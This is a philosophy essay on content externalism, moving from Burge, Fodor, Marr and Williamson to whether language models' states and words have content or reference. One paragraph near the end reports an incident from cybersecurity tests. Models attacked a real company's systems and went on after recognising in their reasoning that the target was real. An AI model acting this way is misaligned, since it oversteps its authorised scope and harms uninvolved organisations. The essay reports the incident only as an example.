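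*Content and Context* (Baker 1994) proposes the no-conceptual-connection test. A difference between two causes is a difference in causal power only if it is not a conceptual truth that causes differing in that way have correspondingly different effects. Thoughts about water lead people to drill for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead them to drill for XYZ, but this is true just because of what it means to drill *for* something, so the difference between the thoughts fails the test. In contrast, if thinking about topology gave people headaches, the connection would not be conceptual, because no analysis of the concept of topology would reveal it.

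Baker's counterexample uses the word "jade", which covers both jadeite and nephrite in English but only jadeite in another community's language. Two duplicates, one in each community, appear on matching quiz shows, where the host asks them to identify a piece of nephrite. Each says "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins a prize, and her duplicate loses. Their beliefs have different truth conditions, and no conceptual truth connects those truth conditions with winning a prize, so broad content passes Fodor's test.

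This is a good objection to the test, but it is weaker evidence that broad content makes a difference to behaviour. A parrot that competed and made the same sounds would have won on the English show and lost on the other, without having any beliefs about jade. The judges' use of the word explains the results. It also helps determine what the contestants believe, which is why the beliefs correlate with the results.

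Others objected to Fodor's reasoning without defending broad content. According to *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992), Fodor interpreted his condition inconsistently, and no consistent interpretation gives the results he wanted. Crawford (2003), in *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, agreed with Fodor that the twins belong to the same psychological kind but denied that this is because the powers of mental states supervene on local neural structure.

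Fodor himself had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology by 1995, when he published *The Elm and the Expert*. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) describes the book as trying to combine a computational account of thinking with the view that content consists entirely of causal or lawlike relations to the world. Fodor had come to think that cases like Oscar's are too unusual for psychologists to need to allow for them. If such cases are rare, psychologists have a reason to tolerate broad content, but that doesn't give them a reason to think it adds anything to the core.

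### Marr's theory of vision

Burge also argued from a scientific theory. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr tried to explain how people work out the three-dimensional shapes of things from flat images on the retina. Many different objects could produce the same flat image, so the image alone does not settle the shape. Marr proposed that the visual system makes up for this with general assumptions about the world. For example, it may assume that a set of points belongs to a single rigid object if they move as points on such an object would. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points on a rigid object, not all in one plane, are enough to determine the points' three-dimensional arrangement.

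Burge argued that Marr's theory classifies visual states partly by the surroundings. A state represents a feature of the world because that feature normally causes it. Suppose that cracks in the pavement normally cause a certain state in our world. In a world with different objects or optical laws, shadows might normally cause it, even though everything in the eyes and brain was the same, and it would then represent shadows. If Marr's theory classifies visual states by what they represent, it would count these as two different states.

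Segal replied that the state has the same narrow content in both worlds. For instance, it might represent something general enough to include both cracks and shadows. Egan doubts that such contents are useful. Each would have to cover every possible normal cause of the state, and it is unclear what this would explain that a property of the image would not.

Egan denies that Marr's theory has to classify visual states by what they represent. In Marr's account, some of the early stages of vision describe only features of the image, such as blobs, the ends of lines and sudden changes in brightness. More importantly, if we moved someone to Burge's other world, Marr's theory would remain true of her. Her visual system would compute the same mathematical functions by the same steps, and only our account of what the results stand for would change. Marr could have specified these functions without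 mentioning the environment, for example as functions on the natural numbers. Egan suggests that he mentioned surfaces and shapes to make the theory easier to understand, to show how vision succeeds in a world like ours, and to connect the theory with the question of how people see shape.

On Egan's view, the mathematical function explains how the visual system gets from one state to the next, but it does not alone explain why the system succeeds. In a world where most things changed shape as they moved, a system that assumed rigidity would perform the same computation and usually get the shapes wrong. So to explain why people see shapes correctly, we must add that most things around us are rigid.

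Philosophers disagree about whether this addition belongs to Marr's theory. According to *Content, Computation and Externalism*, most philosophers deny that computational theories classify states by their content, but Burge and several others think Marr's theory does. *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* concedes that Burge captures something important about the theory, but calls his account "misleadingly incomplete". Egan's argument is strongest if Marr aimed to describe a mechanism, as she says he did. Burge's reading looks better if a theory of vision has to explain how people manage to see what is in front of them. Egan concludes that psychologists sometimes need to classify mental states by the person's surroundings, depending on what they want to explain. Social psychologists, for instance, study what people do in a particular setting, so she expects their theories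 to mention that setting.

### Lighting the stove

Kim's stove example raises the same question about what psychologists want to explain, because he asked them to explain only why the cook turned the knob, not why the burner lit.

However, turning a knob requires a knob, so by Kim's own definition turning one isn't an internal state of the cook. If someone had secretly replaced the stove with a hologram, her wrist would have moved in the same way, but she wouldn't have turned a knob. To be consistent, Kim should say that psychologists have to explain only the movement of her wrist.

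Suppose the cook lights the stove every evening for a month. Usually she turns the knob with her right hand. One evening she is holding a pan and uses her left, on another the knob has come off and she uses pliers, and once the igniter fails and she strikes a match. Kim's kind of psychologist can explain each movement by the cook's internal state at the time. But we may also want to know why such different movements all produced a flame. The obvious answer is that she knows how her stove works.

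Kim could reply that psychologists explain the movements and engineers explain the flame, which is correct for any one evening. But the cook chose each movement to suit the condition of the stove, so her success over the month depends on how well her beliefs fitted the stove. We can't learn this by studying only the cook or only the stove. Kim could say that explaining her success is not part of psychology, but then his thesis is true only because he has defined psychology narrowly.

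### The burglar

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that psychologists need to talk about knowledge even when they are explaining what someone does and not whether it succeeds. He first attacked the idea that belief divides into an inner and an outer part. Slightly simplified, his example concerns a person who has met one kind of animal in the mountains and another in the jungle:

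- In case 1, the mountain animals are tigers and the jungle animals are schmigers, which look just like tigers. The person remembers only the mountain animals and believes that tigers growl.
- In case 2, the tigers live in the jungle and the schmigers in the mountains. The person remembers only the jungle animals and again believes that tigers growl.
- In case 3, the person is internally as in case 1, but the surroundings are as in case 2. He remembers only the mountain animals, which are now schmigers, so he believes that schmigers growl and has no belief about tigers.

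Believing that tigers growl can't be split into an inner condition and a separate outer condition. If it could, the person in case 3 would meet the inner condition, because the person in case 1 does, and the outer condition, because the person in case 2 does. He would then believe that tigers growl, but he doesn't.

Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, reply that the two parts don't have to be separate in this sense. On the accounts they defend, a person believes that tigers growl if he has an inner representation that both plays the right role in his thinking and means that tigers growl. Similarly, you carry a forged banknote if there is a note in your pocket and that same note is a forgery. If we combined the contents of your pocket in one scenario with the facts about forgery in another, you might no longer be carrying a forged note. But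 we could still distinguish the note from its history. Kim and Stich can therefore keep their division, as long as the periphery concerns the history of that particular core.

Williamson accepted that his argument does not refute accounts of this kind, but he doubted that the inner part would explain enough. He described a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house for a diamond, despite the growing risk of being caught. Williamson thought the burglar's knowledge that there was a diamond in the house explained this better than a true belief would. If the burglar believed it was in the house only because someone had wrongly told him it was under the bed, his belief would still be true, but he would probably leave after looking there.

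*Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009) objects that a duplicate of the burglar who was just as convinced would act in the same way, even if a wildly improbable quantum event had made his belief false. This shows that knowing isn't necessary for searching all night. But Williamson claimed only that people who know are much more likely to persist than people who have a true belief without knowing, and a rare exception is compatible with that.

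### How much detail should an explanation include?

Williamson's argument assumes that a less detailed explanation can be better than a more detailed one. Stephen Yablo gave a reason to think so in 1992. He described a pigeon that pecks at anything red and so pecks at a scarlet triangle. Anything scarlet must be red, but the triangle's redness explains the peck better than its being scarlet does, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo proposed that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it includes what the effect required and leaves out what made no difference.

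By this standard, a complete description of the burglar's brain is too detailed to be a good explanation of his search, since he would have kept searching even if a few neurons had been different. The presence of H2O in Oscar's lakes is likewise irrelevant to why he reaches for his glass. But the truth of the cook's beliefs does make a difference to her month of successful dinners, so an explanation of that success should include it. Proportionality therefore favours neither the core nor the whole belief in general.

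Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit explained how a property can be relevant to an effect without producing it. If a sealed flask of water cracks as the water boils, a molecule striking the glass with enough force may have produced the crack. But the water's temperature also helps explain the crack, because at that temperature some molecule or other was almost certain to strike hard enough. They called this a *program explanation*, because the temperature ensures that something will produce the crack, as a computer program ensures that some electrical event in the machine will produce the program's result.

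They applied the idea to broad content. Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass can explain why he reaches for it, because anyone with that belief who wants a drink probably has some inner state that will move their arm. Kim can accept this, since the inner state still moves the arm. People usually explain each other's behaviour this way, because they seldom know anything directly about the inner states. But mentioning H2O adds nothing to the explanation, because Oscar's twin also has a state that moves his arm.

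### Would a fuller description of the core do as well?

To see what knowledge might add, suppose that each of 100 burglars correctly believes there is a diamond in the house he has entered. Half of them know it, and nobody finds the diamond before dawn. Here, a burglar's belief is sturdy if his grounds for it are good enough to outlast a few disappointments, and fragile otherwise. The table gives invented numbers for how many burglars in each group search until dawn.

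| | Sturdy belief | Fragile belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | 36 of 45 | 1 of 5 | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Believes truly but does not know | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Total | 44 of 55 (80%) | 9 of 45 (20%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |

If we know only that a burglar believes there is a diamond in the house, we should give him a 53 per cent chance of searching until dawn. If we also learn that he knows it, the chance rises to 74 per cent. So in this example knowledge predicts a long search better than belief does, as Williamson claimed.

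But if we learn instead that his belief is sturdy, the figure is 80 per cent. It makes no further difference whether he knows, since 36 of 45 and 8 of 10 are both 80 per cent. Writing L for a long search, K for knowledge and S for a sturdy belief:

Pr(L | K and S) = Pr(L | not K, and S) = 0.8

The burglars who know do better overall only because more of them have sturdy beliefs. If sturdiness depends only on what is inside the burglar, a fuller description of the core state explains everything that knowledge seemed to explain.

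Magnus and Cohen give this kind of reply to another of Williamson's examples. A man knocks at your door, and you stay quiet, hoping he will go away. Williamson thought that whether the man takes offence depends more on whether he knows you are in than on whether he believes it, because someone who knows has grounds that your silence won't undermine. Magnus and Cohen answer that a true belief that will survive scrutiny predicts his reaction just as well, and may even predict it better than knowledge does, since people can forget what they know or wrongly talk themselves out of it. The five burglars in the table who know but have fragile beliefs are similar.

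Explaining the man's anger by a belief that *will* survive scrutiny might seem like cheating, since it describes the belief by its future. Magnus and Cohen reply that whatever will make the belief last is already present, and that a theory of why beliefs persist could identify it. Their reply is reasonable if the scrutiny consists of the man on the doorstep thinking over his reasons. But a belief can also collapse because of something the believer later finds, which may not depend on anything inside him now.

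Suppose that another 45 burglars arrive in exactly the same inner condition as the 45 who know and have sturdy beliefs, but the owners of these houses took their diamonds to the bank that afternoon. By midnight, 20 of these burglars have found the bank's receipt and gone home. Of the other 25, 80 per cent, or 20, keep searching until dawn. So 20 of these 45 burglars search all night, compared with 36 of the 45 whose houses contain a diamond. Whether the burglars knew that the diamond was there predicts this difference, but even a full description of their inner condition at the front door could not, because it was the same in both groups.

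An internalist can still explain each burglar's movements if she tracks his core state through the night. Reading the receipt changes his core state, and the new state explains why he walks to the door. Her reply to Williamson therefore succeeds for a movement that happens before the surroundings can affect the person again, or if the surroundings will affect him in the same way whether or not he knows. It also succeeds for longer actions if she may include everything he sees and hears along the way. It fails if she must explain a long search entirely by the burglar's state at the start, and what he meets later depends on whether his belief was true.

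## What counts as inside, and what as context, for a language model?

To explain the burglar's long search, the internalist had to add everything the burglar saw and heard that night to his state at the front door. This is easier with a language model, because everything it receives while running arrives in its prompt, which the operator can record in full.

The word "context" is confusing here because it has two uses. Engineers usually call the prompt the model's context, while for Kaplan a context includes who is speaking, where and when. The prompt is input, so changing it changes the activations. The speaker, place and date are part of the surroundings, as are the things a tool is connected to and the place the training text came from. Apart from some rounding errors, the surroundings affect the activations only through the prompt or the weights.

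### Prompt and surroundings

Suppose a model processes the sentence "Mercury is small" twice, once after a text on the planets and once after a text comparing the atoms of different metals. In each run, a program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network then converts each token into a list of numbers. Older systems stopped at this step, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that they gave "bank" the same list of numbers whether the text was about rivers or money.

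Current language models also start with the same numbers for "Mercury" in both runs, but each layer then uses an operation called *attention*, which weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one and mixes information from them into the current token's numbers. After a few layers, the numbers for "Mercury" contain information from "Venus" and "orbit" in one run and from "zinc" and "electron" in the other. The activations therefore differ, so something inside the network could make one sentence about a planet and the other about a metal.

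Suppose two hotels, one in Glasgow and one in Cairo, use the same model to write notices for their lobby screens. In each hotel, a roof sensor adds the word "wet" to a prompt that is otherwise the same in both and names neither city. Both screens show "It is raining here today." The model's activations are the same too, but each sentence is true only if it is raining in the city where it appears. The Cairo sentence is false, because it is not raining there and the sensor is wet only because a window cleaner splashed it.

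The hotels and their guests use the screens to communicate about the weather outside the door. That may be enough to give the sentence a truth condition, even if the network itself has no "here" and the computer is in Texas. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a similar point about a bank's automated messages. The name "Samuel" refers to different Samuels in different messages because the bank and its customers share a standing intention that it should, even if nobody at the bank is thinking of any of them.

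The manager in Cairo could add a line to the prompt saying that the hotel is in Cairo. The activations in the Cairo and Glasgow hotels would then differ, and the model might write "It is raining in Cairo today." But a hotel in Cairo, Illinois, could use the same prompt. The added line would not distinguish that hotel from the one in Egypt, though it does distinguish both from the one in Glasgow.

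The date also affects the activations if the operator puts it in the prompt. The origin of the training text can affect them through the weights. If people on Twin Earth had used the formula XYZ in their writing, a network trained on their text would have different weights from one trained on ours. If their text instead matched, letter for letter, what people on Earth wrote in 1750, networks trained on the two texts could have identical weights.

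### Copies

Companies that run language models put the same weights on many machines and send each request to whichever one is free. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a single conversation in which servers in New York, Texas and California compute successive replies. If two strangers open a conversation with the same words, and the operator adds nothing about either of them, the two runs start as duplicates, even though their surroundings may have little in common.

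*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers how to describe AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief. Externalism makes this harder, and the paper suggests, as one remedy, describing only the system's narrow content. For the hotel screens, this content might be that it is raining wherever and whenever the notice appears. That description would be the same for both hotels, so a guest would still have to know which hotel she was in to tell whether she needed an umbrella.

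Unlike Kim and his replica, copies of a model share a history. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a more extreme replica, Donald Davidson's Swampman, which lightning assembles by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no past, so he is a problem for theories on which a state gets its content from a history of selection or successful use. Copied weights all come from one training run, so by comparing the copies we can learn whether present surroundings affect content, but not whether training history does. For that we would need two networks with the same weights and different histories, and we are unlikely to find such a pair.

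### Random choices and rounding

In practice, two copies with the same prompt often write different things. One reason is that the program usually picks the next token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance. Once two runs pick different tokens, they have different prompts and are no longer duplicates. Operators can prevent this by fixing the *seed*, a number from which the program computes its random choices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting for this in SGLang, a program for running language models.

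Rounding is harder to control. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a compact number format common in language models. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. The chips that run language models add very long lists of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the amount of work they are doing at once.

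These errors are tiny, but they can change which word a model produces. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, which differed in the type and number of chips and in how many requests the chips processed together. The program always took the most likely token, so nothing was chosen at random. At one point in an answer, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Another gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, and the answers diverged from there. A small reasoning model's accuracy on one set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across set-ups. Using a more precise number format almost eliminated the variation.

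When identical prompts get different answers, the usual cause seems to be a change in the *batch size*, the number of requests that a machine processes together. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that this is the main cause and that the batch size changes with the load on the server. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, fixed the type of chip, the software, the number format and the way the chips shared the work. Repeated runs then gave results identical to the last digit, even on different physical chips of the same type, except for some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. The text of the other requests in a batch never affected the results, but the number of requests could.

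The activations can therefore contain information about how busy the server is, which is in neither the prompt nor the weights. Cankaya proposes that inspectors use rounding errors to check what hardware and software someone has actually been running. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the notice in the hotel lobby is partly about how many other people were using the server.

Landau and Keren use an argument of Fodor's to explain why a correlation like this is not enough for content. Suppose that seeing a dog normally causes a certain state in someone's brain. The state also correlates with the pattern of light that the dog reflects, and a horse in poor light occasionally causes it too. Correlation alone does not explain why the state represents dogs rather than patterns of light, or dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses. The right explanation will have to exclude from a state's content much of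 what one could work out from the activations, including the load on the server.

Rounding doesn't help the internalist with the two hotels either. The rounding errors could be the same in both, and an engineer can make sure that they are. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same model, set-up, prompt and random choices always produce results that are identical to the last bit. They built a program to meet this definition and found no mismatches in 5,488 comparisons on seven models, in which they varied the batch size and other conditions. The program is slower than the usual software, so most operators will probably accept small differences. But if both hotels used it, their activations would match exactly, and the two notices would still be about different cities.

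### Where does the system end?

Whether two runs are duplicates also depends on what we count as part of the system. Philosophers have mostly discussed this to find out which thing, if any, could be a mind. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates. The *model* is the abstract function that the weights define, and a *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running it. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A *thread* is the conversation itself, even if the operator switches to another model halfway through. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to threads, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think one conversation with two models involves two minds. All three reject the physical instance, partly because one chip can handle many unrelated conversations at once.

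We can choose a boundary for the core state without deciding whether there is a mind inside it. The boundary must enclose enough to explain the output, and we then check which differences in content remain unexplained. The table compares four possible boundaries.

| What is inside | What it determines | Differences in content that remain unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | How likely each next token would be after any possible prompt | All differences between conversations, such as whether "Mercury" is a planet or a metal |
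| Weights and the activations for the newest token | How likely each next token is now | Differences due to earlier text that has left no clear mark on those activations, such as which of two sisters "she" is, as well as those in the next row |
| The same, with the stored results of earlier tokens | How likely any continuation of the text is | Differences due to surroundings that have left no trace, such as which city is "here" and which liquid is "water" |
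| The whole system, with retrieval and tools | What it would look up and which commands it would send | Which customer a file describes, which computer an address leads to, and still which city and which liquid |

The weights appear in every row because activations are of little use without them. Beckmann and Butlin point out that one model can't use another's stored results, because those results fit only the weights that produced them. Their example is an experiment in which the model Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Activations associated with "rabbit" appeared before the line began, and the line ended with that word. If a different model took over after the first two words, it would have to process the text again from the beginning, and it might end the line with "habit" instead.

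As the network processes a token, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers for it. Roughly, one indicates what kind of information the token offers, and the other contains that information. The network uses these lists when it processes later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, each prediction at the 101st token draws on these lists through 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

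Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results carry far more than the transcript could. That may matter for minds, but it hardly affects the choice of a core state, because the weights and the text already determine the stored results. In the program that Qin and colleagues built, every stored result provably equals what the network would get by reprocessing the earlier text. Beckmann and Butlin likewise accept that when ordinary software moves a conversation to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the stored results from the transcript, and the activations are essentially the same as before.

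But they are not exactly the same. Qin and colleagues also tested vLLM, a widely used program, with a small Llama model. They let the model write an answer, gave the same text to a fresh copy and compared the numbers behind the predictions at each point. The numbers matched to the last digit in only 53 of 384 comparisons, but these are again rounding differences. If we ignore them, two runs with the same weights and the same prompt also have the same stored results, so the third row of the table is the natural choice for the core state of a language model. It includes everything that the prompt contributes and leaves out only things in the surroundings.

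The fourth row adds *retrieval*, in which a program fetches documents and inserts them into the prompt, and *tools*, which are programs that the model can operate by writing commands. Oddly, this boundary puts a document inside the system even if the program never fetches it and it has no effect on the activations. Two assistants with the same weights and prompts would therefore not be duplicates if their stored documents differed, even if neither assistant ever retrieved one.

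A wider boundary explains a few more differences. If an assistant writes that Samuel's payment is late, and its files contain only one Samuel, the file helps to explain which Samuel the sentence is about. But another bank could have an identical file on a different Samuel. We could extend the boundary to include the customers, the hotel roof and the city, until we reached Horgan's base, the entire physical world. What is inside would then determine content, but only because it included everything. If the boundary is narrower, the externalist conclusion of *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies, and even complete knowledge of a speaker's computational architecture could leave us far from knowing what the speaker's words mean.

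What a model's tools are connected to can determine whom its actions harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had been given access by mistake. In one test, the made-up target had the same name as a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, which it took to be part of the exercise. With the same weights and prompt on a sealed network, it could not have reached anyone real, so its surroundings settled whose computers it attacked. But the attacks were not simply a case of mistaken identity, because what the model found entered its prompt, and in all four runs the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system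 was real, yet carried on. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as lax security, and left open how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet. It is also unclear which company the name in the prompt referred to during the attacks, though arguably it was still the made-up one, just as Oscar's "water" still refers to H2O on his first morning on Twin Earth.

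## What makes a language model's words refer, if they do?

A model's weights and prompt can fail to determine which city or which liquid its sentence is about. In that case, either something outside the network determines this, or the sentence is about nothing until a reader interprets it.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the question with an example adapted from Putnam. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to leave tracks that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants haven't said anything about anyone. A language model that produces the sentence might be like Luke or like the ants.

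### The history of a word

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Luke had never heard Peano's name until he read a one-sentence article that mistakenly said something of Peano that is true of Gödel. This is the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano, so if his beliefs determined whom he meant, he would be talking about Gödel. He is talking about Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back, through a chain of speakers and writers, to Peano himself.

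Sceptics about language models argue that a model receives only strings of characters, that strings alone don't determine what they stand for, and that the model's words therefore can't refer. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings have a history. "Peano" occurs in the training text because people wrote about Peano, and this is so whether or not anything in the network registers it. In outline, their argument is:

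1. People can refer to something with a word even if they have never encountered it, couldn't recognise it and have mostly false beliefs about it.
2. What they need instead is to belong to a community whose use of the word goes back to the thing.
3. A model trained on the community's text may belong to it in the relevant sense.
4. If so, the model's words refer.

In support of the third step, which they don't claim to have proved, they point out that current models use words in conversation much as other members of the community do. They limit their conclusion to the model's words and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

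On this account, internal states don't determine whether a name refers to Peano rather than Gödel, but they may matter to whether the model belongs to the community. Referring to elms, for example, may require being ready to infer that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen think models can meet this requirement with little difficulty, since they learn connections between words best. Luke's case shows that a speaker need not intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, but he may need an implicit intention to use the word as his community does. That requirement is harder to meet. A child can have this intention without being able to describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have it too, and warn against asking more of models than of children.

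They end with Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen connected to his brain. Izzy learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would agree that he can refer to Peano. This shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so a sceptic can grant that he refers and still say models lack the intentions he has.

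### The bank's credit score

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's layers and the calculation that produced the number, but neither answers her question. The bank also tells her that the developers trained the network to match human assessors' scores in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same initial network might have learned to estimate people's political affiliation.

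The last point doesn't show that internal computation fails to settle content, because different training would also have produced different weights.

Cappelen and Dever think the usual externalist theories of reference are modelled too closely on human beings. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The system keeps this information in something like a *mental file*, a store of what it has gathered under one name. The file can be full of mistakes and still be about Peano if most of it comes from him. On this view, internal states hold the information, but the causes of those states determine whom it is about, and the system needs no beliefs or intentions to refer.

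### Bats and an aardvark

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both accounts. They argue that words have meaning only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions, so what models write has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions help to determine what she says. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks that is what she means. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. Her listeners' more natural interpretation doesn't change what she said, so her own intention must help to determine it. Intentions also determine which language a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain.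 Since any string of characters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, they conclude that every meaningful use of words requires such attitudes.

The attitudes can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she means the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak. On this view, internal states are essential to reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models have no suitable ones:

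- The program that cuts text into tokens often splits words in places that have nothing to do with meaning.
- "Bat" gets the same list of numbers in both of its senses.
- Training rewards the prediction of tokens, so if a model has implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which.
- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its numbers stand for language.

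They take Mandelkern and Linzen to hold that people use a word with its conventional meaning if they acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. They agree that someone can use a word with its conventional meaning while knowing little about the referent, but they deny that acquiring the word is enough. Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, said that someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

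Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to speak as the community does would not settle which kind of bat Sita means. In their account of deferring to others, someone who reads about Peano on a web page acquires a concept there, and this concept explains her later uses of the name. If she named an aardvark "Peano", a new concept would explain those uses. They conclude that a model can't defer even implicitly, because it has no concepts of this kind.

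One objection to Cappelen and Dever's view that a name refers to its dominant source is a dilemma. If the network has to store information about the source, it can't meet the requirement, because it has no beliefs in which to store it. If it doesn't have to, it is unclear what the dominant source is. Many people are called Muhammad, but the model has one list of numbers for the name. Perhaps no single person is the dominant source, or perhaps a famous boxer is, in which case the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. The objection also holds that most effects don't represent their causes, so a causal link to a source isn't enough for reference.

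The aardvark example shows that a word's history isn't sufficient for reference when a speaker has decided to use the word differently. It is less clear that a speaker who makes no such decision needs a further intention to defer. Mandelkern and Linzen answer the boot example by accepting that a model trained on varied text may belong to many communities at once, and that its reference may be indeterminate as a result. They think the same is true of people, to a smaller degree.

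The claim about "bat" is mistaken of the whole network, since the surrounding text changes the activations, as it does for "Mercury". So a model may well have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and one of these may lead it to write the word, which would resemble what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. They could reply that separating two uses of a word doesn't make either use about an animal. This reply is a better argument than the one about tokens, but it requires an account of what would make the states about an animal.

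### The same text in another language

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give another example in which, unlike in the SmartCredit story, the weights stay the same. They imagine a language, English\*, with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the training text were otherwise the same, a network trained on English\* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English and write the same sentences.

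Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier has no intentions, and they think that models similarly pass on meaning from their training text because models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a model would have written the same thing even if its words had meant something different, so it is sensitive only to statistical patterns.

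But a photocopier also fails this test. If Carson had written the same words in English\*, the machine would have made the same copy, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. So the copies' meaning can't depend on the copier's sensitivity to meaning. The more important difference is that a copier reproduces what somebody wrote, whereas a model composes sentences that perhaps nobody has written before.

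Externalists can accept English\*, since they expect the words of two networks with the same weights to refer to different things if those words have different histories. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that internal organisation alone determines reference. It also threatens Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's more modest proposal that a model can mean something by "and" because it uses the word according to the rules of logic. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electrical switch follows the same pattern if its output is on only when both inputs are on. The pattern gives "and" its meaning only if the things it connects are already statements.

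Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who conclude that what models write is meaningless, argue that people can still learn from it because they pretend a competent speaker wrote it. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, takes "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what readers supply in this way *ersatz meaning*. But pretence doesn't seem to describe how a bank's automated message to Samuel works, since the bank means the message to be about him and stands behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this, because the intention belongs to the bank and not to the network. Their conclusion would then hold for text that nobody has adopted as their own.

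### Selected for carrying information

Other philosophers start with the network's internal states and ask what could make them about anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for older AI systems in 1990. He asked whether one could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the same problem arises for systems that compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols. They ask how such a system's states can refer to things in the world whether or not anyone interprets them. They don't claim that a system with such states would understand language.

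The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions. An internal state must stand in an appropriate causal-informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The second condition comes from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories holding that what a state represents depends on its function. This condition is meant to exclude accidental correlations and make error possible. For example, frogs snap at small black flying objects because enough of those objects were flies, so a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake.

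Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post about the paper, say that training text satisfies the informational condition indirectly. People write about what they perceive, and a network trained on their writing can carry information about those things. For the selection condition, they rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, further training that makes a model's answers more helpful, harmless and accurate. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, it has been selected for carrying information about the world.

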